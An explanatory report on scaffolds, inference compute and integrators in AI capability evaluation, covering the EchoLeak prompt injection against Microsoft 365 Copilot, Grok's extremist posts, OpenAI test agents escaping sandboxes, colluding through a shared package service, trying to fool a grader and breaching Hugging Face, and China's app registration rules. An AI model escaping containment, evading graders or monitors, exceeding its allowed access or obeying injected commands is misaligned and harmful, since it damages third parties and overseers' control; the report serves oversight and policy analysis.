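*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. The scaffolds were ReAct, a team of planner, actor and rater, and one that writes a full plan before acting. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 varied by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffold, while that of GPT-5.5 varied by only 6. The Opus figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14. ReAct also had a different set of web tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

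Other groups have found differences of a similar size. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *AgencyBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 20.5% higher in its developer's agent kit than in a general scaffold, though on only ten scenarios.

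Several careful comparisons found that changing the scaffold made almost no difference. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR measured Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 in its own general scaffolds and again in Claude Code and Codex, the commercial coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. When it resampled the results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. The commercial tools are designed to be used with a person present, which may have lowered their results. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes finished by offering further help when there was no user. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports that when three newer models attempted AI research tasks in three scaffolds, each model's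 best score out of three attempts changed by no more than 0.035 between scaffolds.

Small comparisons need particular caution because scores can change between runs of the same test. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score changed by four tasks out of 15 when the researchers changed its scaffold. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained two tasks out of 15 when they reran the same test.

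The difference between two scaffolds seems to depend mostly on the quality of the weaker one. METR compared well-built scaffolds, which gave a model roughly the same abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the strongest model in a minimal scaffold with the strongest agent anyone had built. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that in late 2024 the better scaffold raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40%. A pre-release test that used only a minimal scaffold would have badly underestimated what customers could do with the model a few months later.

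Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can differ greatly in cost. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports pass rates within 8 percentage points of each other for the same model, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, using public data on 18 models, found cases where a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. A cheaper scaffold lets people with less money reach a model's best score, though it doesn't raise that score.

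### Extra computing time

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), mostly at AISI, used a simple scaffold and gave models between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens on tests of coding, maths, medicine, general expert knowledge and hacking. When the running text grew too long for a model to read, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. Larger token budgets raised scores substantially in most of these fields. Medical questions were an exception, probably because a model can't check its own medical advice the way it can check a program.

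Larger token budgets made models much better at hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking tasks that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time rose from about two hours to about 14 hours.

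AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much additional budget as the one before.

### Whether the gains shrink as models improve

A stronger model might need less help from scaffolds, since it can plan and check its own work. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI found that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. In AISI's data, the gap between the minimal scaffold and the best agents had begun to narrow by the end of 2025, but the institute couldn't tell whether scaffolds had become less useful. The models may have been close to the top of the benchmark, or good scaffolds for the newest models may not have been built yet.

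Starace predicted before the experiment that the strongest models would depend least on their scaffold, but the results contradicted this. On the easier tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Anthropic model, had a much larger gap between scaffolds than Opus. On the harder tasks, Opus gained the most of the three Anthropic models, at least once the spoiled runs were left out. A plausible explanation is that a strong model already completes most of the easy tasks in any scaffold, while a weak one can't make much use of a plan on the hard ones. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a November test on scientific work, compared four models in both Claude Code and Codex and found that neither tool was consistently better.

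The evidence on computing time is clearer and suggests larger gains. AISI found that newer models made better use of extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in the length of hacking tasks they could complete was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A test with a small fixed token budget therefore underestimates each new generation by more than the last.

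Overall, the gains from basic scaffolding are probably shrinking, partly because developers now train models to do much of that work themselves. Step-by-step reasoning was an optional addition in 2023, but many models now do it by default. The gains from specialised scaffolds and large budgets don't appear to be shrinking. Gundlach and colleagues had too little data to measure a trend, but they also expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so.

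### Stronger tests and safety margins

Davidson and colleagues recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities with the best techniques available, treat the result as a lower bound, and leave a "safety buffer" by restricting a model before it reaches the level considered dangerous. The buffer allows for improvements that others might add later.

According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its original study of time horizons, put less effort into the others, and treats its published figures as lower bounds. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, models' scores rose significantly after Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold, test environments and token limits it uses for that benchmark in February 2026.

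Anthropic's 2023 policy is one example of how a developer can set a safety margin. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and it reached the danger threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. Davidson and colleagues describe these numbers as a conservative choice but give no calculation behind them. The low pass mark makes sense against an attacker who can keep trying, since a 10% chance per attempt gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. It does not account for tasks that the model never completes in testing but would complete with ten times the tokens. Only the rule about half the tasks allows for such abilities, and nobody can tell whether half is low enough without knowing how many more tasks the model would pass with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

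With the smaller budget, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking task leading models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. With the larger budget, the models could complete tasks seven times as long, which is nearly three doublings, or roughly 13 months of progress. If a developer had tested with 2.5 million tokens and left a margin worth six months of progress, the larger budget would have exceeded that margin even without a better scaffold.

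Outsiders can't easily check how developers choose their margins. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They think thresholds should include safety margins. The median overall score was 18%, and every developer scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on terms that can't be measured, such as "severe". The grades cover written commitments, and a developer may be more careful in practice. But if a company doesn't state the risk it will accept, nobody else can judge whether its margin is large enough.

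The margin also needs to be larger for some releases than others. Davidson and colleagues note that a developer can leave less room if it monitors how customers use its model and can cut off a dangerous use. A developer that releases downloadable weights can do neither, so the margin has to cover every scaffold that anyone builds for as long as people keep copies.

### Non-model gains and the companies that produce them

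In June 2026 a group with nine of its eleven members at Google DeepMind argued that better testing by developers will not be enough. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, use the term *non-model gains* for improvements that don't come from a better base model. They describe three kinds:

- *Inference gain* comes from more computing time at the moment of use.
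- *Systems gain* comes from scaffolds, tools and prompts, and from fine-tuning for a narrow use.
- *Asset gain* comes from combining a model with something that its developer and testers lack, such as classified data, government expertise or military hardware.

They also expect gains from robot bodies, models that keep learning after release, and large numbers of AI systems interacting with one another.

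Goemans and colleagues draw their evidence from other people's work, and it is strongest for the first two kinds of gain. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Google's Big Sleep, which connects a model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Companies outside the big laboratories have since built systems that help to find vulnerabilities, and in autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code for spying. Asset gain has much less support, as expected when the assets are secret. Goemans and colleagues cite Davidson's work for the claim that specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. Davidson's closest figure for such data is 1,700, from a set of estimates,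 some of which Davidson and colleagues thought implausibly high.

Goemans and colleagues therefore argue that governments and companies should look beyond developers to "system providers", which are integrators. They think most integrators add nothing important to what a model can do, and that asking all of them to follow a leading laboratory's safety practices would be neither feasible nor useful. But a company might build a coding assistant or general agent that is far more capable than the model inside it. That company knows its system best, so it should take at least some responsibility for it. It could test for dangerous abilities and add safeguards, as developers do. Goemans and colleagues think this matters most for coding, cybersecurity and AI research. Developers would help by explaining what their tests did and didn't cover.

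They admit that picking out the relevant companies from so many is difficult. They suggest that developers watch public agent leaderboards and online forums for new techniques, and that cloud companies might look for unusual patterns of computing use, though they doubt heavy use would stand out enough. Leaderboards would reveal a start-up that advertises its scores, but not a criminal group, or a bank that builds a powerful agent for its own staff. Cloud companies can't see models that run on someone else's machines.

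Goemans and colleagues also answer the objection that governments should concentrate on the base model because it limits what any scaffold can achieve. There is good evidence for that objection. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent software, reports that replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 in one scaffold raised the score on a coding benchmark from 49.0% to 73.2%. Scores for Opus 4 and 4.5 across three scaffolds ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, and the newer model probably explains some of that difference. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing models remains necessary, but reply that non-model gains let more people reach dangerous abilities, even if the best model still sets the upper limit. A second objection is that rules for integrators are premature because integrators are so numerous and varied. Goemans and colleagues answer that governments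 should prepare now instead of waiting for model testing to fail.

Even if they are right, their argument covers only a few integrators, mainly those that build specialised agents for hacking, coding or research. It would not cover the company that makes the accountants' email assistant, because the assistant could do harm without any unusual ability.

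## Three incidents involving settings and connections: Microsoft Copilot, Grok and Hugging Face

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

An assistant with ordinary abilities can still leak a company's secrets through its connections. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs, ran on OpenAI models in 2025, so Microsoft was the integrator. Microsoft's main addition was a search step called retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, the software searches the mail, files and chats the employee can open and adds the most relevant passages to the text the model reads.

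According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential company data by sending an employee a single email, without the employee doing anything. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished the patch in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 but says there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously.

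Testing the OpenAI model alone could have measured how often it obeys commands hidden in a document, but not whether Copilot's search would put a stranger's email next to a confidential file, or whether Microsoft's defences would stop the resulting attack. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected commands and got around its removal of links, both of which were part of Copilot rather than the model.

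Microsoft was best placed to review Copilot, and its customers could at least decide which files it was allowed to search. Outside researchers found the flaw, and the official response seems to have been small. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, the public notice of the vulnerability, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product and includes an entry from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Nobody had to approve Copilot before Microsoft sold it.

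A government reviewer probably would not have found this particular attack, since Aim Labs used a technique it described as new. But a reviewer could have spotted the dangerous combination of connections much more easily from a plain description of what Copilot could read and where its output could go.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. Willison had already seen similar attacks on about a dozen other products.

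The combination is dangerous because a language model reads the integrator's instructions, the employee's question and the stranger's email as one run of text. Developers train models to give the integrator's instructions priority, but that training produces only a strong tendency, as it does with refusals. So a command in the email sometimes takes effect, and the model then acts with all the access the integrator gave it.

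The accountancy practice's email assistant has all three elements, since it opens client folders, reads mail from anyone and sends messages. Removing any one would protect the folders. If the assistant couldn't send messages or open links, a planted command could spoil a summary but the attacker would receive nothing. If it read only text that the practice's staff had written, outsiders couldn't give it commands. Without access to the client folders, an attacker could make it send unwanted emails but not tax returns.

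Filters are weaker protection than removing a connection, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of planted commands and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. If the assistant has no way to send anything out, repeated attempts don't make it less safe.

Most integrators won't want to remove a connection, since customers buy an email assistant to read mail, look things up and reply. They can narrow the connections instead, for example by letting the assistant write only to addresses already in the client's file, or by having a person approve anything with an attachment. Integrators can also easily overlook some of the ways data can get out, such as in the web address of a link or picture.

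An integrator often adds these elements months apart. Each addition may look harmless to the person approving it, so someone has to review the whole configuration whenever a connection changes.

### Grok's posts of July 2025

Instructions can cause harm even when no private data is involved. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and one version replies publicly to users on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 that version praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The model was probably Grok 3, because xAI launched Grok 4 the following day. xAI developed the model, built the bot and ran it, so it was the developer, integrator and deployer. The company gave the model standing instructions and other users' posts to read, and published the replies immediately, without a person checking them.

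xAI apologised on X on 12 July. Its statement gave the root cause as "an update to a code path upstream of the @grok bot", which it called independent of the underlying language model. The update was active for 16 hours. According to xAI, it brought back old instructions that left the bot susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. The company quoted some of them. One told Grok to tell it like it is and not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment.

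xAI blamed a software change that restored old instructions, which is slightly different from saying that somebody rewrote them. The evidence also doesn't fully support calling the cause "independent" of the model. No outsider is known to have repeated xAI's experiments, and a model with firmer training might have ignored the same instructions. Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes the model at least as much as its instructions. Two days before the incident, xAI's public copy of Grok's prompts had also gained a line telling the bot not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI didn't list that line among the causes in its apology.

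In a test under its usual instructions, the model would probably have behaved much better than the bot did on 8 July. An evaluator could have given the model a range of bad instructions to see how readily it followed them, but only xAI could have known that old instructions were about to return. A review before the bot's launch would also have missed the problem, because the change came later.

A reviewer could have usefully examined how xAI approved changes. In May 2025, after Grok had inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification to the bot's prompt and promised tighter checks on such edits. The July failure came less than two months later. It also shows how hard it is to define a substantial modification, because restoring a few sentences would look trivial if measured by the number of lines changed.

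Reuters reported in July 2025 that, in response to Grok's posts, a Turkish court had blocked some of its content and Poland's digital minister intended to report xAI to the European Commission. Within a week of the posts, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including xAI.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking abilities. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and has to write an attack that retrieves a hidden string of characters. KQED points out that OpenAI had told the agents to hack but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

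The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

OpenAI had deliberately configured the agents differently from its products. It turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, as developers often do for such tests, and used plainer instructions than those in its products. It launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets that let them run for days. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the sandboxes shared Artifactory, a service for installing software packages, and the agents could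 use it to communicate with each other and get out of their sandboxes.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

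On 8 July a stuck agent discovered that it could create folders in Artifactory whose names other agents could read. It asked for help in a folder name. Within days about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way. They quickly worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automatic grader to read their records and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. They began looking for ways to fool the grader.

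On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 took part in the attack. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 attacking agents that joined in the busiest hour, and 97 of the 100 had mentioned getting information about the grader, or access to it, as a motive. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 of the programs that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how agents had obtained their flags, so agents could have passed just by submitting them.

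Staff had seen warning signs earlier. OpenAI says that agents began leaving one another notes in Artifactory during training in May. On 26 June agents obtained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Heavy agent traffic crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. Hugging Face shut the intruders out on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

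### The models' conduct and their containment

OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the configuration mattered a great deal. When it reran ExploitGym with the scaffold and instructions from its products, the models' tendency to compromise computer systems fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. A second model that OpenAI uses to review risky actions would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. The company also says that its monitors of models' written reasoning, which were off during the original tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

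Even so, a hundredfold reduction may not be enough. One agent set up the main message board, one found the credentials, and the rest could use whatever those agents posted. Among tens of thousands of agents, a few might still start something similar. The hundredfold figure comes from OpenAI's preliminary experiments, and METR did not examine safeguards.

The models' conduct also contributed. Agents often wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and then attacked it anyway. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined. A few refused, including one that described the attack as malicious. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*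 reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

METR's account also has gaps. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR could not run the research model. The records were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, read most of them. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it, though it noticed no case of this. It still had unusually good access, with about 1,300 complete records and six days at OpenAI's offices.

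Testing a single copy of the research model would probably have missed most of this. METR thinks that even a long-running agent of similar ability would not have managed alone what the agents achieved together, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the message board. The best early evidence was in OpenAI's training records, which showed the same habits on a smaller scale.

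The incident fits poorly with the case for reviewing integrators. OpenAI was both the developer and the only user of the research model, and the harm came before any release. A pre-release government test would not normally have covered the model either, since OpenAI didn't plan to sell it. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors.

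A deployment-context review could cover such a test if the law treated a developer's test environment as a deployment configuration. In late June a reviewer could have asked which services the sandboxes shared, which monitors were running and who had the authority to stop a run. Who had that authority mattered on 27 June, and OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

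### What officials did after the break-in

State officials acted first through letters and subpoenas. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states wrote to OpenAI about the agents' escape and the attack that followed. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* puts the coalition at 15 states. It also incorrectly says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, when the research model never left the company. Officials who think of AI oversight in terms of releases may easily make that mistake.

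Alabama went further and issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

California already had some control over OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that Bonta approved OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The company carries out this review itself, and it did not prevent the break-in. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards, the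 Los Angeles Times reported.

These actions may establish who was responsible, but the law they rely on is unsettled. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in legal liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. METR wants independent investigators to examine such incidents, including their origins in training. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's own inquiry was much narrower and happened because OpenAI agreed to it.

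### How many agent products disclose safety tests

All three companies knew more about their configurations than outsiders did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what the makers of 30 widely used agents tell the public. It covers general-purpose products that act with limited supervision and that ordinary users can set up without programming. For each agent, it records 45 kinds of information as of the end of 2025.

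Staufer and colleagues found safety documents about the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, for only four of the 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (The number is two in another passage of the paper.) The makers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 agents and documented outside tests for only three.

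OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made the four agents that have their own documents, and all three companies train their own models. So the index contains no such document from an integrator that builds on another company's model, although most of the agents in it rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

Eight of the 45 kinds of information concerned safety, and the gaps there were largest for business software.

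| Type of agent | Agents in the index | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |

Makers of business agents mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for example, sells a tool that companies use to build their own agents on OpenAI models. It says an outside firm tested the product by trying to break into it, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. By default a person must approve the agents' actions, but a customer can set up agents that start automatically and act without approval. Staufer and colleagues describe the finished agent as a joint product of HubSpot and the customer, neither of which can fully see what the other contributed.

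Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, had one of the highest levels of autonomy in the index. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of it as an agent and no outside testing. Security researchers had shown in 2025 that Comet could act on commands hidden in a web page, and that another attack could extract data from services connected to it. EchoLeak also involved hidden commands and the extraction of connected data.

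Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. Evaluators can concentrate on the few models that most of these products share, but buyers won't learn from the results which tools an agent can use or when it has to ask permission.

The index measures disclosure, and a company may test its agent thoroughly without saying so. Staufer and colleagues read public documents and did not test the agents. They invited every company to correct its entry, but only four gave substantive comments. Some makers will have published more since the end of 2025. The selection favoured large companies and excluded specialised products, such as an email assistant for accountants. Small integrators may well disclose even less, but the index has no figures for them.

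## China's registration of apps that call approved models

In China, a company that adds a chatbot to its public app usually has to tell the authorities which model the chatbot runs on, even if it didn't train the model. This procedure is called *registration*. Companies that run their own models go through a heavier procedure called *filing*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, handles filing, and its local offices handle registration. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's latest count, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

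### Services that have to file or register

Both procedures are based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (CAC, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023), which took effect in August 2023. The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including companies that offer a model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software call another's. Organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public are exempt, so a hospital's assistant for its own staff would fall outside the rules.

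Article 17 also requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" to carry out a safety assessment and file a description of their algorithms. The Measures don't define the phrase, but in practice it seems to be read broadly. According to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (2026), the companies and public bodies that registered apps in May and June 2026 include the appliance maker Gree, the ride-hailing company Didi (for its customer service bot), a fund manager and a provincial hospital. Sabio writes for AppInChina, a consultancy that sells help with these applications.

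The Measures do not mention registration or two tiers. The CAC sets out the division in its regular notices, which assign to local offices any app or function that "directly calls" the abilities of a filed model, through an API or otherwise. The lighter tier therefore seems to depend on notices and local guidance, with no published national rule setting out its conditions.

An app can register only if its model has already completed filing. Sabio advises that an app calling an unfiled foreign model can't normally use this lighter procedure, even if a Chinese company runs the app. In effect, integrators who want to use it have to choose a model that the state has already examined.

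The accountants' email assistant might need neither procedure, because the integrator sells it to firms rather than the public. Sabio thinks closed business services need to be assessed case by case, since local offices can differ on who counts as "the public".

### What applicants submit and officials test

Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau has published one of the more detailed official descriptions of registration, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Applicants describe the product, how its algorithm works, its training data and how they moderate content. They also submit the service agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Only companies applying for full filing have to include a safety assessment report.

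Applicants must also provide test accounts, some with the product's extra content filters and some without. Officials can then compare what the model writes with what users would see. The US centre also tests models with reduced safeguards, but it focuses mainly on hacking and weapons.

In Guangzhou's procedure, the provincial office checks the documents and tests the product. If the product passes, the office sends the application to the CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology again. An applicant who fails at the provincial stage has to revise the documents or adjust the model before trying again. The guide gives the same steps for filing and registration, although the CAC's notices leave registration to local offices. It is therefore unclear how much of this testing an app goes through when its owner only registers it.

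The requirements for full filing are better documented. A national standard in force since November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), sets requirements for training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), applicants typically report tests for unlawful output, discrimination, invented facts and vulnerability to attempts to trick the model. They also test whether the model refuses questions it should and whether it refuses too many others.

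Sabio, a consultancy, reports that there is no uniform national checklist for registration. A typical package includes proof that the underlying model has completed filing, a description of the product's data flows, an explanation of its instructions, knowledge bases, plug-ins and agents, and the results of safety test questions. Together, these materials come close to describing the deployment configuration. The local office may then test the product and ask for changes. Sabio advises companies to allow several weeks to several months. It has an interest in making the process sound demanding, but most of the items it lists also fit the Guangzhou guide.

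Once an app is running, its owner must show users the model's name and its filing number or the app's own launch number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Owners must also label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. The display rule should prevent surprises like the one over the base model of Cursor's Composer 2, at least for apps that call a filed model directly.

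### Altered weights and other changes

Consultants say that whether an app needs registration or full filing depends mainly on whether the model's weights have been altered. Sabio lists fine-tuning, merging models and running an open model independently among the changes that will probably require full filing. New instructions or a new user interface usually won't require it.

The Interim Measures, the CAC's November notice and the Guangzhou guide do not mention fine-tuning as a trigger for full filing. The consultants' reading that it is one is a reasonable inference from the words "directly calls", since a company that has retrained a model is no longer simply calling the one that the state examined. Zhu and Lü (2026), two Chinese lawyers, confirm in their guide *企业AI备案了吗？* that regulators have published no measurable threshold. They suggest weighing whether the weights changed, whether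 the model's abilities changed substantially, whether the company now controls the model independently and who is responsible for its output.

If regulators apply this reading, an integrator that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand old letters and offers it to the public would have to test the fine-tuned version. The experiments on fine-tuning also suggest that this testing is needed.

Changes to other parts of an app get less attention than changes to its model. Zhu and Lü think that new instructions, new workflows and a connected knowledge base don't ordinarily change an app's status. Yet EchoLeak and, by xAI's account, Grok's posts arose from these parts of a product. Sabio, however, warns that a new knowledge source or agent ability may make the original assessment out of date. An integrator that wants certainty has to ask its local office.

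Official records appear to change rarely after approval. In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded a change to the filing information of one service, out of more than 1,100 that had completed filing by the end of August. Chinese developers update their models far more often. Some updates may fall under new filings or leave the recorded details unchanged, but the published list probably shows little about how a product has changed since officials looked at it.

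### Growth since the end of 2025

China had recorded 748 filings and 435 registrations by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By the end of October 2026, filings had grown by two-thirds and registrations had more than doubled. The table follows the CAC's announcements, with February's figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and August's from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

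| Date in 2026 | Filed services | Registered apps | New filings in two months | New registrations in two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 796 | 481 | 48 | 46 |
| 30 April | 868 | 530 | 72 | 49 |
| 30 June | 988 | 598 | 120 | 68 |
| 31 August | 1,112 | 731 | 124 | 133 |
| 31 October | 1,245 | 955 | 133 | 224 |

New registrations overtook new filings in July and August. One likely reason is a national enforcement campaign that began in April and targeted unregistered apps. Companies also have more filed models to choose from each month.

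Local offices now register more than 100 apps a month, so the state can clearly handle individual products in large numbers. The work is unevenly spread, and as of January Beijing had registered 147 apps, about a third of the national total at the time, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). Still, 955 registered apps is a small number for a country with China's software industry, so either many public apps fall outside the rules or many companies haven't complied.

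### Enforcement

The results of the campaign suggest that non-compliance is common. According to Zhu and Lü, officials dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products in the campaign's first phase and removed more than 6 million items of content. The product total covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many had skipped filing or registration. Shanghai's internet regulator also announced in June that more than 14,000 agents had been removed from platforms there, according to *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026). The national figure may include some of these.

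In September the CAC (2026) published ten recent enforcement cases, two of which concerned generative AI services. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that gave users access to several other companies' models. Officials found that it had not carried out the required safety assessment, warned it and ordered it to correct the problem and discipline those responsible. A company in Sichuan ran a WeChat mini-program that offered AI chat and image generation. It had neither labelled the output nor carried out the assessment, and officials ordered it to take the program offline.

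The Jiangsu case shows that regulators will act against an integrator that only passes requests to other companies' models. It also makes the rules harder to interpret, because Guangzhou doesn't ask companies that register to submit a safety assessment report. Companies may have to carry out an assessment even where they don't have to submit the results, or the Jiangsu company may not have qualified for registration. The CAC's summary doesn't make clear which explanation is correct.

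In both cases the CAC cited a risk to "content safety" and described no harm to a user. Neither company was fined, although companies in several of the other cases were fined for ordinary data security failures. Under the Interim Measures, where no other law sets a penalty, officials can warn a company, criticise it publicly and order corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses or the case is serious.

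App stores provide another means of enforcement. Xie and Zhao (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect. The store's operator told the developers that they lacked the permits that earlier rules on synthetic media required.

### The July 2026 rules on humanlike services

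Since 15 July 2026, further rules have applied to AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as virtual companions. These rules depend on how the product interacts with users, regardless of which model it runs on. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research are not covered unless they involve continuing emotional interaction (Zhen, 2026, *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能，AI拟人互动新规将施行*).

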